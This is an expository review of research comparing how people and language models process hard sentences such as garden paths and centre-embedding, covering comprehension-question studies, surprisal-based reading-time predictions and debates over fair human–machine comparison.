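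They also asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI program that makes images from text, to illustrate the sentences. For "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew the boy washing the dog, which is a real misreading, as with "Anna dressed". It drew the reversed sentence correctly. Pictures of hunting are weaker evidence of misreading, since an illustrator who draws a man hunting has to decide what he is hunting, and the deer is already in the scene.

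The second study extended the comparison to seven structures and 31 models. Before each test, the models saw four solved examples, none of which used the structures under test. Each hard sentence had an easier control. For example, the reduced relative "The chef hired last month worked overtime" was paired with "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime". GPT-5 (2025) was the newest model in the study. It can't run without reasoning, so Amouyal and colleagues tested it at low and then high reasoning effort. The last column of the table is the low-effort score plus the change they report for high effort.

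| Structure | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, control | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or subject (garden path) | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| Noun or verb (garden path) | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| Noun phrase or sentence complement (garden path) | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| Reduced relative (garden path) | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| Multiple negatives | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
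| Level 2 centre-embedding | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| Two similar nouns | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

An example of the noun-or-verb type is "The complex houses married soldiers", in which "houses" first looks like a noun but is the verb. "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" has two similar nouns and is followed by a question about whether the barber climbed the mountain.

People found all seven structures about equally hard, scoring an average of 25.8% on the garden-path types and 32.4% on the others. GPT-5 at low effort averaged 46.8% on garden paths and 93.7% on the rest. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses and similar nouns strain working memory, which models have more of, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. More memory would not help with that. They say this explanation needs its own experiments. Oh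 and Linzen (2026) similarly list stronger short-term memory among the reasons models now predict words better than people do.

For the object-or-subject type, most wrong answers seem to come from the inference that the man was hunting the deer, rather than from the garden path. The control reverses the clauses, which removes the garden path, yet GPT-5 scored slightly lower on the control (27%) than on the garden-path version (32%). People scored only 19.1% on the control. Christianson and colleagues faced the same objection.

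The garden path itself matters much more for two other types. GPT-5 scored 33 points lower on reduced relatives than on their controls, and 35 points lower on the noun-or-verb type. The controls allow the same inference, so it can't explain those differences. Even in these types, a few questions can be answered from general knowledge instead of the sentence. After "The complex houses married soldiers", the question is "Are there complex houses?" and the expected answer is "no", although such houses do exist.

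The questions about negative sentences have a similar weakness. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that one can ignore any head injury, however trivial, so the expected answer to "Can you ignore head injuries?" is "yes". Someone who understood the sentence but answered from medical knowledge would be marked wrong. Asking what the sentence means, instead of what is true, would help distinguish misreadings from answers based on medical knowledge.

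### What more reasoning changes

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort improved its scores on the four garden-path types by 29 to 55 points but barely changed its scores on the other structures. Those scores were already near the maximum, except on multiple negatives, where GPT-5 still got about one question in six wrong.

The gains on garden paths probably have more than one cause. At high effort, GPT-5 scored about as well on reduced relatives and the noun-or-verb type as it had on their controls at low effort, as expected if the extra steps allowed it to find the correct structure. On the object-or-subject type, it gained 55 points although the garden path had not been lowering its score. There, it more likely switched from answering whether the man probably hunted the deer to answering whether the sentence says he did.

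Other models gained less. More effort raised the scores of o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, by 2 to 21 points on the garden-path types. The smaller o4-mini's scores changed by at most 3 points in either direction on garden paths but rose 13 points on level 2 centre-embedding. Very small models often got worse. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 28 to 51 points on the garden-path types. Qwen-32B, from the same family, gained 44 points on sentence complements and nothing on the object-or-subject type.

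These changes are less certain than they look, because Amouyal and colleagues ran each model only once with reasoning on but averaged the other scores over eight prompts. In their first study, asking models to think step by step made no significant difference. Written reasoning seems to help mainly models that are already strong.

### The same order of difficulty

A model can score far above people and still find the same structures hard, as o4-mini did. With no ties, the formula for the rank correlation is:

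rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of structures and *d* is the difference between a structure's two ranks. For o4-mini, four structures are one place away from their human rank and the other three match. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/336, or 0.93. Among open-weight models, Qwen-32B with reasoning came closest to the human order, with a correlation of 0.86.

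Larger models generally correlated more strongly with people. The main remaining difference was that garden paths were harder than the other structures for models but not for people. The correlations were higher when Amouyal and colleagues compared only the garden-path types with one another, or only the other three structures.

Seven ranks are a small basis for such comparisons, and some of the human ranks are uncertain. People scored 28.0%, 29.7% and 32.3% on three of the structures. With about 400 answers per structure, chance alone could easily produce differences of 2 or 3 points. Another group of participants might therefore rank those three differently, which could change a model's correlation with the human ranking even if the model stayed the same.

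The first study also compared results for individual sentences, which is a finer measure. Every model, even the small ones, ranked the six types of sentence in roughly the human order, but only the larger models came closer to people on which particular sentences were hard. The study also tested copies of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in its training. The match on individual sentences improved as the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on more text, but the 1-billion-parameter version showed no such improvement.

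People answer less accurately on a hard sentence than on its control, and Amouyal and colleagues also checked whether each model did. They found that models of middling strength usually did, while the weakest and strongest often did not. Very weak models are close to guessing on both versions, as when Qwen-0.6B scored 52% on sentences with two similar nouns and 51% on their controls. Very strong models get almost everything right on both. GPT-5, for example, scored 98% on level 2 centre-embedding and 95% on the easier right-branching version.

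Amouyal and colleagues call the range in between the "sweet spot". It differs by structure, because models must be stronger to master structures that are harder for them. On sentences with two similar nouns, every OpenAI model except GPT-4o was too strong to fall within it. On reduced relatives, nearly all the models they tested still showed the human pattern.

This result is partly arithmetic, since two scores near 100% can't differ by much. The test also counts a difference of any size. GPT-4o counts as human-like because it scored 98% on sentences with two similar nouns and 99% on the controls, while GPT-4.1 scored 100% on both and doesn't. GPT-5 at low effort fails the test on the object-or-subject type, but its scores of 32% and 27% are far too low for the reason to be that the model is too strong. Amouyal and colleagues found the most exceptions to their rule on that structure, and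 they attribute this to how little the two versions differ for people.

### How much rereading helps people

People in both studies saw one word at a time and could not look back, while the models could use the whole sentence. An exchange about much simpler sentences gives some idea of how much this difference matters.

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 short texts without deep nesting. One read "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. They tested seven models and 400 people, asking every question three times. As a group, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 did best, with 83% right, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon with 66% each. People got about 90% right, and 51 made no errors. Dentella and colleagues concluded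 that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

The people in that experiment had the text and the question on the screen together. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* reports a preregistered follow-up in which Adele Goldberg and three colleagues gave the same 40 items to 120 people. Half saw each text and question on one page and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared and scored 73.0%, below GPT-4 (81%) and Falcon (76%) when those models gave one-word answers. OpenAI's o1 made no errors.

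Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, because people mostly reread when they have failed to understand. That is a good reason to use it to study ordinary human comprehension. But the one-page version, which allows rereading, is fairer for comparing people with a model, because the model can still access the text when it answers. On that version, people did slightly better than GPT-4 and worse than o1.

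They also objected to the answer key. In 40% of the items, the question was about an action that people often return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the correct answer to whether Molly was kissed was listed as "no", though Donna may well have kissed her back. People made more errors on these items, as did two of the weaker models, Bard and Gemini. Dentella and colleagues had noticed that some people might read "kiss" as mutual, but they still scored "yes" as an error. In the 2026 journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues treat the pattern as a sensitivity that people and models share.

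Scoring the models' open-ended answers was another source of error. Two people who re-marked them for Goldberg and colleagues judged that Dentella and colleagues had marked 25% too harshly or incorrectly. Goldberg and colleagues also measured probabilities in Llama 2, as Hu and Levy recommend. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one on all 40 items, although it had answered only about two thirds of the questions correctly when asked.

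If removing the text lowers people's scores by 12 points on simple sentences, it could lower them more on nested ones, where a reader who has lost track of a noun needs to go back for it. Human scores vary widely with the procedure. In Hardt's survey, people got 89% right at level 1 and still 53% at level 3. In the second study by Amouyal and colleagues, people scored only 36.9% on sentences with a single nested clause and two similar nouns.

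The 36.9% is also suspicious because the question about the barber has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The five-second limit is unlikely to explain the shortfall by itself, because people got 95.4% on simple questions under the same limit in the first study. But a general tendency to say "yes" would raise the score on those simple questions, where "yes" was correct, and lower the score on the barber question, where the correct answer is "no".

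*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) deals with both problems. "Yes" is the right answer to exactly half of its questions, so a tendency to say "yes" can't raise or lower the overall score. The researchers also make the task harder for the model instead of giving people more time. They insert arithmetic problems into a sentence and ask the model to solve them before it answers a question about the sentence. In a control task, the model sees the same text but is told to ignore the arithmetic. If it does worse only when it has to solve the problems, the cause is the extra work rather than the added text.

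## Predicting reading times from model probabilities

Comprehension questions show how a person or a model finally interprets a sentence. Reading times show where people had trouble along the way, and researchers can compare them word by word with a model's surprisal. John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 proposed surprisal theory, which holds that the time needed to process a word is proportional to its surprisal. In this theory, readers slow down at the disambiguating word of a garden-path sentence because it is improbable, as they do at any other improbable word, so its probability should predict how much they slow down.

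### Why an improbable word should take longer

In Hale's version, readers keep every structure that fits the words so far and give each one a probability. A new word rules some structures out, and its surprisal measures how much probability disappears with them:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ (total probability of structures that fit after the word / total probability of structures that fitted before it)

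Suppose a reader who has reached the end of "The girl fed the lamb" gives a probability of 15/16 to the structure in which the girl did the feeding and 1/16 to the one in which somebody fed her the lamb. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The word "was" can't come next in the first structure and has a probability of 1/4 in the second, so its overall probability is 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64, which is a surprisal of 6 bits. After "The girl who was fed the lamb", only the second structure is possible, so "was" has a surprisal of 2 bits. The extra 4 bits come entirely from the low probability the reader had given to the correct structure.

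This calculation has no reanalysis step, because the reader had the correct structure all along. Two-stage theories need a separate repair process. In *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) acknowledge that surprisal theory would be preferable if it fitted the data, since one mechanism is simpler than two.

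Levy showed that a word's surprisal also equals the total change in the reader's beliefs about the sentence when the word arrives. On his account, grammar, meaning and context affect reading time only through the word's probability. A researcher can therefore test the theory without knowing which structures the reader has in mind, as long as a program supplies the right probabilities. Language models became the usual source of these probabilities.

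### From bits to milliseconds

A test also needs a rate for converting bits of surprisal into reading time. Nathaniel Smith and Levy estimated in 2013 that each extra bit adds about 4 milliseconds in self-paced reading, where people press a key to reveal each word. An earlier experiment had found a slowdown of 70 milliseconds in object-or-subject sentences. Van Schijndel and Linzen calculate that surprisal can explain that slowdown only if the disambiguating word has 70 / 4 = 17.5 more bits in the ambiguous sentence than in the control, which would make it about 185,000 times less probable.

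They estimated their own rates from ordinary sentences that people had read alongside the garden-path ones. Part of the delay from a difficult word appears on the words after it, which researchers call spillover. Each bit of a word's surprisal under one of their models added 1.10 milliseconds to the reading time of the next word, 0.37 to the second and 0.39 to the third, with no reliable effect on the word itself. A difference of 4 bits would add about 7 milliseconds in total.

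Under the theory, each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time in any sentence, so the researchers had to estimate the rates from ordinary sentences. If they had fitted the rates to the garden-path sentences, a higher rate could have hidden the shortfall they were looking for.

Van Schijndel and Linzen used two recurrent networks. They trained one on 80 million words of Wikipedia, where sentences average 27 words, and the other on soap-opera dialogue, where they average nine, in case Wikipedia had made complex constructions too familiar. Both networks predicted some slowdown in all three common types of garden-path sentence, but far too little. They also predicted more difficulty for sentence complements than for the object-or-subject type, whereas people slowed down less on sentence complements, by an average of 15 milliseconds compared with 28.

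An error in the conversion rate can't explain both problems, because a rate high enough to predict the slowdown on sentence complements would still be too low for reduced relatives.

### Giving syntax a separate weight

People read to understand, so they may care more about structure than a program that only predicts words does. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* by separating surprise at a word from surprise at the sentence's structure. For example, "microbes" is a rare word, but it is structurally unsurprising where a noun is expected.

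The researchers trained four networks to predict both the next word and its supertag, a label for how a word combines with its neighbours. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree" and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", where it takes an object. Syntactic surprisal is the surprisal of the supertag, averaged over the possible labels when the right one is still uncertain. They then estimated a separate rate for converting each kind of surprisal into reading time.

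Using both ordinary and syntactic surprisal gave the largest predicted slowdowns at the disambiguating word, but they were still at most about a tenth of the human slowdown. For reduced relatives, replacing ordinary surprisal with syntactic surprisal added about 3 milliseconds to the prediction at that word, and using both added less than 1 millisecond more. Language models may well give syntax too little weight, but correcting for this with syntactic surprisal closes only a small part of the gap between predicted and human slowdowns.

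### A benchmark with 2,000 readers

The earlier experiments were too small to rank the garden-path types reliably. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people for the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark. Each person read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 test sentences, with only four from any one condition, so that practice would not shrink the effects. Each set of garden-path sentences used the same disambiguating word in all three types.

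The table shows how much longer people spent on the word after the critical one than on the same word in a control sentence.

| Type | Example | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms |
| Object or subject | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms |
| Sentence complement | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms |
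| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately | 57 ms |
| Relative clause describing the more distant noun | Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything | 27 ms |

For reduced relatives, GPT-2 and a recurrent network each predicted a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds, roughly a thirtieth of the slowdown in human readers. The predictions were about a tenth of the human figure for sentence complements, a fifth for the third garden-path type and a seventh for agreement errors. The models also did not distinguish the three garden-path types, although human slowdowns differed clearly between them.

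Reduced relatives slow readers by more than 300 milliseconds over the disambiguating word and the next two. Even at Smith and Levy's rate of 4 milliseconds per bit, that delay would require 75 extra bits of surprisal, so the words would have to be about 40 billion trillion times less probable than in the control. The difference in GPT-2 was about 4 bits.

Surprisal did somewhat better at predicting which sentences of a given type were harder. Among object-or-subject sentences, the slowdown ranged from 59 to 258 milliseconds. Surprisal explained about half of the explainable variation for sentence complements and less for the other two garden-path types. On the ordinary sentences, adding surprisal to word length, frequency and position improved predictions only slightly. A model's good fit to ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that surprisal drives reading times.

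Many readers who slowed down still misunderstood the sentence, so the slowdown can't simply be the time people need to find the correct structure. When Huang and colleagues asked questions like "Did the girl feed the lamb?", only 44% of answers were correct for reduced relatives and 37% for the object-or-subject type. The average slowdown can also obscure very different reactions. If a third of readers paused for 600 milliseconds and the rest read on without noticing a problem, the average would be 200 milliseconds, though no reader slowed down by that amount.

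The benchmark also included relative clauses nested at level 1, such as "The bus driver that the kids followed". Surprisal theory predicts the difficulty at "the kids", where readers learn that the bus driver isn't the subject of the relative clause. But people slowed down at "followed", where Gibson's theory predicts trouble connecting the verb with a distant noun. Huang and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because difficulty at "the kids" may have spilled over onto the verb.

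### Reading on and going back

Self-paced reading combines every kind of difficulty into one delay before a key press. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people reading the same materials. They split the data by whether the reader moved forward or back from the disambiguating word, and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models with different designs and training.

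In Timkey and colleagues' eye-tracking study, when readers moved forward from a word, surprisal largely predicted the extra time they had spent on it. Whichever model supplied the estimates, surprisal did not predict how often readers went back or how long they spent rereading. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal accounts for routine structure-building, but that detecting or correcting a mistake takes additional effort that surprisal does not capture.

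*Large-scale eye-tracking while reading benchmark shows surprisal captures early fixations* (Timkey, Arehalli and colleagues), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, combined both kinds of occasion. In that analysis, GPT-2's surprisal predicted the time readers first spent on the disambiguating word for two of the three garden-path types. For reduced relatives, the prediction was too small by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 28 in self-paced reading.

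Surprisal's success on forward movements may be partly due to how the researchers sorted the data. Readers who notice a problem are more likely to go back, so the forward movements include fewer serious difficulties. Even so, the result makes it less likely that language models simply assign the wrong probabilities to words, because surprisal should then fail on forward reading too.

### A model trained to match the slowdown

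The failure of existing models doesn't prove that no model could succeed. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tried to build one that would, by adjusting GPT-2's parameters so that reading times calculated from its surprisal came closer to the benchmark's human times. For each test, they held out one pair of sentences of each type and removed from the training data any pair that had the same ambiguous verb as a held-out pair or the same words around the disambiguation.

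The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted on the held-out sentences, at the word after the disambiguating one.

| Type | Before training on reading times | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
| Sentence complement | 19% | 83% |
| Object or subject | 15% | 73% |

The adjusted model also put the three types in the same order as people did. Its surprisal predicted reading times in three collections of ordinary text better than before, although the model had become worse at predicting the text itself. Its accuracy on the BLiMP grammar pairs fell only from 82% to 80%.

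Some of what the model learned carried over to other constructions. After the model was trained only on reduced relatives, its predicted slowdown rose from 10 to 52 milliseconds for sentence complements and from 18 to 49 for the object-or-subject type. Yoshida and colleagues take this as evidence of a general mechanism. A narrower pattern might also explain the result, because all three types have a verb, a noun phrase that looks like its object, and then another verb.

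The method did not work on relative clauses like the one about the bus driver. After training on them, the best version of the model reproduced only 22% of the slowdown at the verb, and its predictions for ordinary text mostly got worse. So the training can't make surprisal match every pattern, at least with so few sentences.

Yoshida and colleagues point out that this success creates a problem for surprisal theory. Under the theory, some set of probabilities predicts reading times, but the theory doesn't specify how to obtain them. A researcher could therefore take almost any set of reading times and work backwards to probabilities that fit. Hale had assumed that expectations come from how often people encounter words and structures, but the adjusted GPT-2's probabilities came partly from the reading times they were meant to explain.

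An independent check would compare the model's probabilities with what readers expect. The usual method is to give people the start of a sentence and count how many continue it with a particular word. But van Schijndel and Linzen note that measuring very low probabilities this way might take millions of participants. Yoshida and colleagues suggest making the theory testable by training models on only as much ordinary text as a person might encounter, or by looking for evidence that the brain holds several structures at once.

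### Keeping fewer structures open

A language model might predict "was" better than a person does because it keeps more interpretations open. Readers who drop the structure in which somebody fed the girl have no reason to expect "was". Timkey and colleagues tested this idea in a separate 2026 study without eye-tracking, using recurrent neural network grammars, which build tree diagrams of a sentence as they process it and use them to predict the next word.

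After each word, the program kept only the most probable trees, and the researchers varied how many it kept from 1 to 1,000. They expected garden-path effects to be larger with fewer trees. This was mostly true, and the effects were generally largest with 2 to 10 trees. They were smallest with one tree, because the program analysed both the ambiguous sentence and its control so badly that the disambiguating word was surprising in both.

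Even the largest predicted effects were far smaller than the human ones, including when the researchers removed every correct tree so that the program had to predict "remained" from the wrong structure alone. In Hale's calculation, a word that is impossible in every remaining structure has zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal. A trained network still gives an ungrammatical continuation some probability, and these networks gave it far too much to predict a slowdown as large as the human one.

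The program also predicted reading times on ordinary sentences better when it kept more trees. No single limit on the number of trees can therefore give the best fit to both ordinary and garden-path sentences.

### Measuring only the change in structure

A word's surprisal reflects both how unexpected the sentence structure is and how unexpected the word is within that structure. In the invented garden-path example above, "was" had a surprisal of 6 bits, of which 4 came from the change of structure and 2 from the choice of "was" over other words that would also have fitted. Surprisal can also differ when the structure is the same, as "table" is more surprising than "cat" after "The dog chased the".

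Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose to measure only the structural part. They trained a parser to give probabilities to complete trees for a sentence while the later words were still hidden. Its training data were English sentences that linguists had annotated with their structure. For each new word, the researchers calculated how far the probabilities had moved:

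syntactic belief update = (1 / (α − 1)) × log Σ p(tree) × (p(tree) / q(tree))^(α − 1)

Here *q* is the probability of a tree before the word, *p* is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all trees. A higher α gives more weight to changes among the most probable trees. When α approaches 1, the result cannot exceed the word's surprisal, so the measure can predict a longer slowdown than surprisal does only if each bit of structural change adds more reading time than a bit of surprisal.

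This measure ranked the three garden-path types in the same order as human readers did, while ordinary surprisal and syntactic surprisal did not in the same tests. The syntactic surprisal of "remained" depends only on how unexpected that word's supertag is, so it can't reflect the change in the role of "fed". Higher values of α gave a closer match, as expected if readers keep only a few likely structures in mind.

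The predicted slowdowns were still too small, especially when the researchers used ordinary sentences to estimate the conversion rate. The measure also did not explain why some sentences are harder than others of the same type, and syntactic surprisal generally did better at this. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the structural change is nearly identical within a type, so their measure varies little between those sentences. The measure does separate the three types correctly, but that amounts to only a few successful predictions. Zhou and colleagues leave centre-embedding to later work and expect that it may require a measure that includes memory.

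### How different architectures respond

GPT-2 predicts each word from only the words before it, while masked models such as BERT predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared the two designs on 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences. For a masked model, they hid one word at a time and measured how improbable it was under the model, given the rest of the sentence.

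At the disambiguating word, the average difference between a garden-path sentence and its control was 3.09 for the left-to-right models and 1.32 for the masked ones. Most of the gap came from object-or-subject sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the averages were 6.18 and 2.51. When a masked model evaluates "ran", its input includes "into the woods", which is evidence that a verb belongs there. Baitalik and Datta also looked at the words that follow to see how long the disruption lasts. The difference from the control averaged about 4.8 for the two GPT-2 models but only 0.15 for DeBERTa, the most stable of the masked models.

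These scores come from different calculations, so a difference of 3 in one design isn't directly comparable with a difference of 3 in the other. Only two left-to-right models passed the researchers' technical checks, and both were versions of GPT-2. The study also has no human data. Still, it shows a problem with using masked models to predict reading times, because these models use the end of the sentence, which someone reading word by word hasn't seen when they reach "ran".

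### Why larger models fit worse

Among weaker language models, those that predict text better also predict reading times better, as researchers had expected. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that within several families of transformers, the larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. People slow down at unfamiliar names, even ones that appear thousands of times in a large model's training text. The larger models assigned too little surprisal to names in particular, apparently because they had memorised so much of that text.

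Later studies have found the same pattern, and Yoshida and colleagues found that models around the size of the smallest GPT-2 best fit ordinary reading. Oh and Schuler (2025) varied how finely models divide words into pieces and found that this also affects how well surprisal predicts reading times.

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can calculate next-word probabilities from each one. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ordinary text, surprisal from a large model's early layers fits reading times better than surprisal from its final output. The poor fit of large models therefore applies to their final predictions, and predictions from earlier layers may be closer to human expectations.

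For garden-path sentences, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that later layers came closer to the human slowdown. The early layers gave the disambiguating word almost the same surprisal in both versions of a sentence, perhaps because "the lamb remained" looks normal by itself. Every layer of all 19 models underestimated the slowdown, including in a model with 66 billion parameters. These are older models with openly available weights, not the systems behind current chatbots, but the trend gives no reason to expect a more powerful predictor to close the gap.

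### Readers who forget part of the sentence

Unlike a transformer, a reader can't consult every earlier word exactly as it was. Richard Futrell, Gibson and Levy built a theory on this difference in 2020. In *lossy-context surprisal*, the reader predicts the next word from an imperfect memory of the sentence instead of the sentence itself:

difficulty(word) = average over possible memories of −log₂ P(word | memory)

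The reader fills gaps in memory with whatever is likely, given their experience of the language. In the complete version of an earlier example, "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", a reader with perfect memory who has reached "admitted" still expects one more verb, so "met" might have a surprisal of 4 bits. A reader who has forgotten one "who" may think that the sentence already has all its verbs, which might raise the surprisal of "met" to 14 bits. If both memories are equally likely, the average is 9 bits. Forgetting therefore makes the correct third verb harder, as in Christiansen's experiment, where people preferred the sentence without its middle verb.

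The theory can also explain why the missing-verb effect differs between languages. A German reader is used to clauses that end with their verb, and so has good reason to expect three verbs even with an imperfect memory of three nouns. An English reader with the same imperfect memory is more likely to infer a simpler sentence. Futrell and colleagues reproduced this contrast with small artificial grammars. The theory can assume that readers forget equally in both languages, which fits the finding that German speakers show the effect when they read English.

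In 2022, Michael Hahn, Futrell, Levy and Gibson turned the idea into a model that works on real English. The model can keep only a limited number of words in memory, and it learns which ones are most useful for prediction. They call the approach resource-rational because it makes the best use of limited memory. The model forgets predictable words such as "that" more readily, since it can usually restore them from context.

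This predicts that the first noun in a level 2 sentence affects how surprising the final verb is. In "The fact that the doctor who the lawyer distrusted annoyed the patient was surprising", a reader who forgets "that" will probably restore it, because "that" nearly always follows "the fact". If the sentence begins with "the report" instead, the reader may restore "the report by the doctor". "Annoyed" then seems to be the main verb, and "was" is unexpected. In Gibson's theory, both sentences require the same storage, and ordinary surprisal gives the first noun little influence because "that" is visible. Hahn and colleagues confirmed the predicted difference in two reading experiments in English.

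Modelling forgetting helps much less in predicting reading times for garden-path sentences. Huang and colleagues expect it to make the predicted slowdown even smaller, because a reader who reaches "remained" could decide that they had missed a comma after "attacked" and carry on. The same reasoning could explain why agreement errors, which no other structure can repair, slowed people down by only 57 milliseconds. People may blame a typing mistake or their own memory. If Huang and colleagues are right, a single model of forgetting won't explain both centre-embedded and garden-path sentences.

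### Where the fault lies when a prediction fails

Researchers who predict reading times from a language model assume that the model's probabilities match the reader's and that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal. A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and it is weak evidence about the model's syntax. GPT-2 gives the disambiguating word more surprisal in the ambiguous version of all three garden-path types, so it responds to the structure. A system that kept the correct structure available should be less disrupted by the ambiguity than a person is. The slowdown predicted from its probabilities would then be too small to match human reading, but this wouldn't be evidence of worse syntax.

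How strongly the failures count against surprisal theory depends on the version. The version in which experience with text sets the probabilities and each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time has done badly with hundreds of sets of probability estimates. The version that requires only some suitable set of probabilities remains tenable, but the adjusted GPT-2 suggests that it may rule out little. Zhou and colleagues also raise the possibility that reading time rises faster than surprisal. This would increase the predicted reading times for garden-path sentences, but it would not clearly help a model that assigns the three types equal surprisal to reproduce the human ranking.

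Even if surprisal theory is false, people may not build one structure and then repair it. The rereading in the eye-tracking data is the best evidence for repair, but people may also go back because they are confused or want to check a word. Yoshida and colleagues say that surprisal and reanalysis could both be right, if surprisal describes how much work a word demands and reanalysis describes how the mind does it. Two-stage theories have not faced the test that surprisal failed because, as Arehalli and colleagues point out, it is often unclear how to derive a slowdown in milliseconds from them. A two-stage model that predicted the slowdowns of 202, 150 and 64 milliseconds in advance would be much stronger evidence for reanalysis than another failure of surprisal.

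## Which standard should a machine be held to?

GPT-2's word probabilities predict far less slowing at the disambiguating word of a garden-path sentence than human readers show. That is a fault in a model of human reading, but it could be an advantage in a program that only has to extract the meaning. Since the same result can count for or against a system, each way of scoring needs its own justification.

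### Scoring against the rules

The argument for the rule standard has four steps:

1. A grammar determines which sentences are correct and who did what to whom in them.
2. People who know the grammar still make mistakes because their memory, time and attention are limited.
3. A computer program has none of these limits.
4. A program that knows the grammar should therefore make no mistakes, so any mistake reveals a gap in its knowledge.

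The claim that people's mistakes come from limited memory has good support. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, contrast nested sentences with "John ate apple the", which is bad outright. Nested sentences get worse by degrees as levels are added, and they improve when the innermost noun is a pronoun. Limited memory can explain both facts, neither of which a rule of grammar against deep nesting would explain.

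The claim that programs have no such limits is weaker. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that researchers can run image-recognition programs through the same trials many times without worrying about fatigue. Dentella and colleagues went further and expected a model's grammaticality judgements to be at least as steady as a person's. Hardt suggested that a system without human limits might come close to pure competence. But a program that never tires can have other limits, such as the amount of computation it does before each word or a preference for common verb forms. In Hardt's tests, GPT-4 got worse with each added level of nesting and recovered after a few examples, and fatigue caused neither change. A program's mistakes may therefore have causes other than missing knowledge.

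The rules themselves are also open to dispute. Speakers disagree about some of them, and on those sentences a perfect score only shows agreement with whoever wrote the labels. Unlimited nesting raises a different problem, because it comes from a theory and not from anyone's judgement of a level 5 sentence. According to *Complexity of Scrambling* (1994), nobody can say in advance which properties of language belong to competence. Suppose that people's understanding simply breaks down beyond level 1. Whether a linguist can write that limit into the grammar depends on the type of grammar. A finite-state grammar, which has a fixed number of states, can allow nesting up to any level the linguist chooses. In a context-free grammar, which expands one symbol at a time, a rule that allows one level allows them all:

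- sentence → noun phrase + verb
- noun phrase → "the" + noun (+ relative clause)
- relative clause → noun phrase + verb

A grammar that lets a noun phrase take a relative clause produces "The rat the cat chased died". The relative clause contains another noun phrase, which can take its own relative clause, and so on without end. To stop at one level of embedding, a linguist would have to add a limit from outside the grammar or write separate rules for each level. The usual judgement that a sentence with five levels is grammatical therefore rests on a preference for simple, general rules. That preference is reasonable, but a model that rejects such a sentence contradicts a theory rather than speakers' intuitions.

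Questions about meaning mostly avoid both problems. After "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", the only defensible answer to "Who did the student like?" is "the teacher", and people who work through the sentence with brackets agree on it. The rule standard is much more secure for such questions than for verdicts on marginal or very deeply embedded sentences.

### Giving people and models a fair test

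A researcher can avoid disputes about rules by using human performance as the standard. People are the only undisputed users of language, so a system that does as well as they do on the same test should have at least as much of the ability being tested. This argument assumes that the test is the same for both and that the score measures the ability.

Firestone (2020) addresses the first assumption in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He asks when machine failures that look strange to people reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises his advice as three requirements, which the examples in the table apply to sentences.

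| Requirement | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Limit the machine as people are limited | Make the model solve arithmetic problems while it processes a sentence |
| Limit people as the machine is limited | Make people choose between "interrupt" and "interrupts" before they see the next word |
| Fit the task to whoever is taking it | Give people instructions and give the model worked examples |

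Fitting the task to the test-taker can mean using different procedures for people and machines. Lampinen points out that psychologists who compare species already do this. Animals can't follow spoken instructions, so the psychologists train them on many examples to convey the task.

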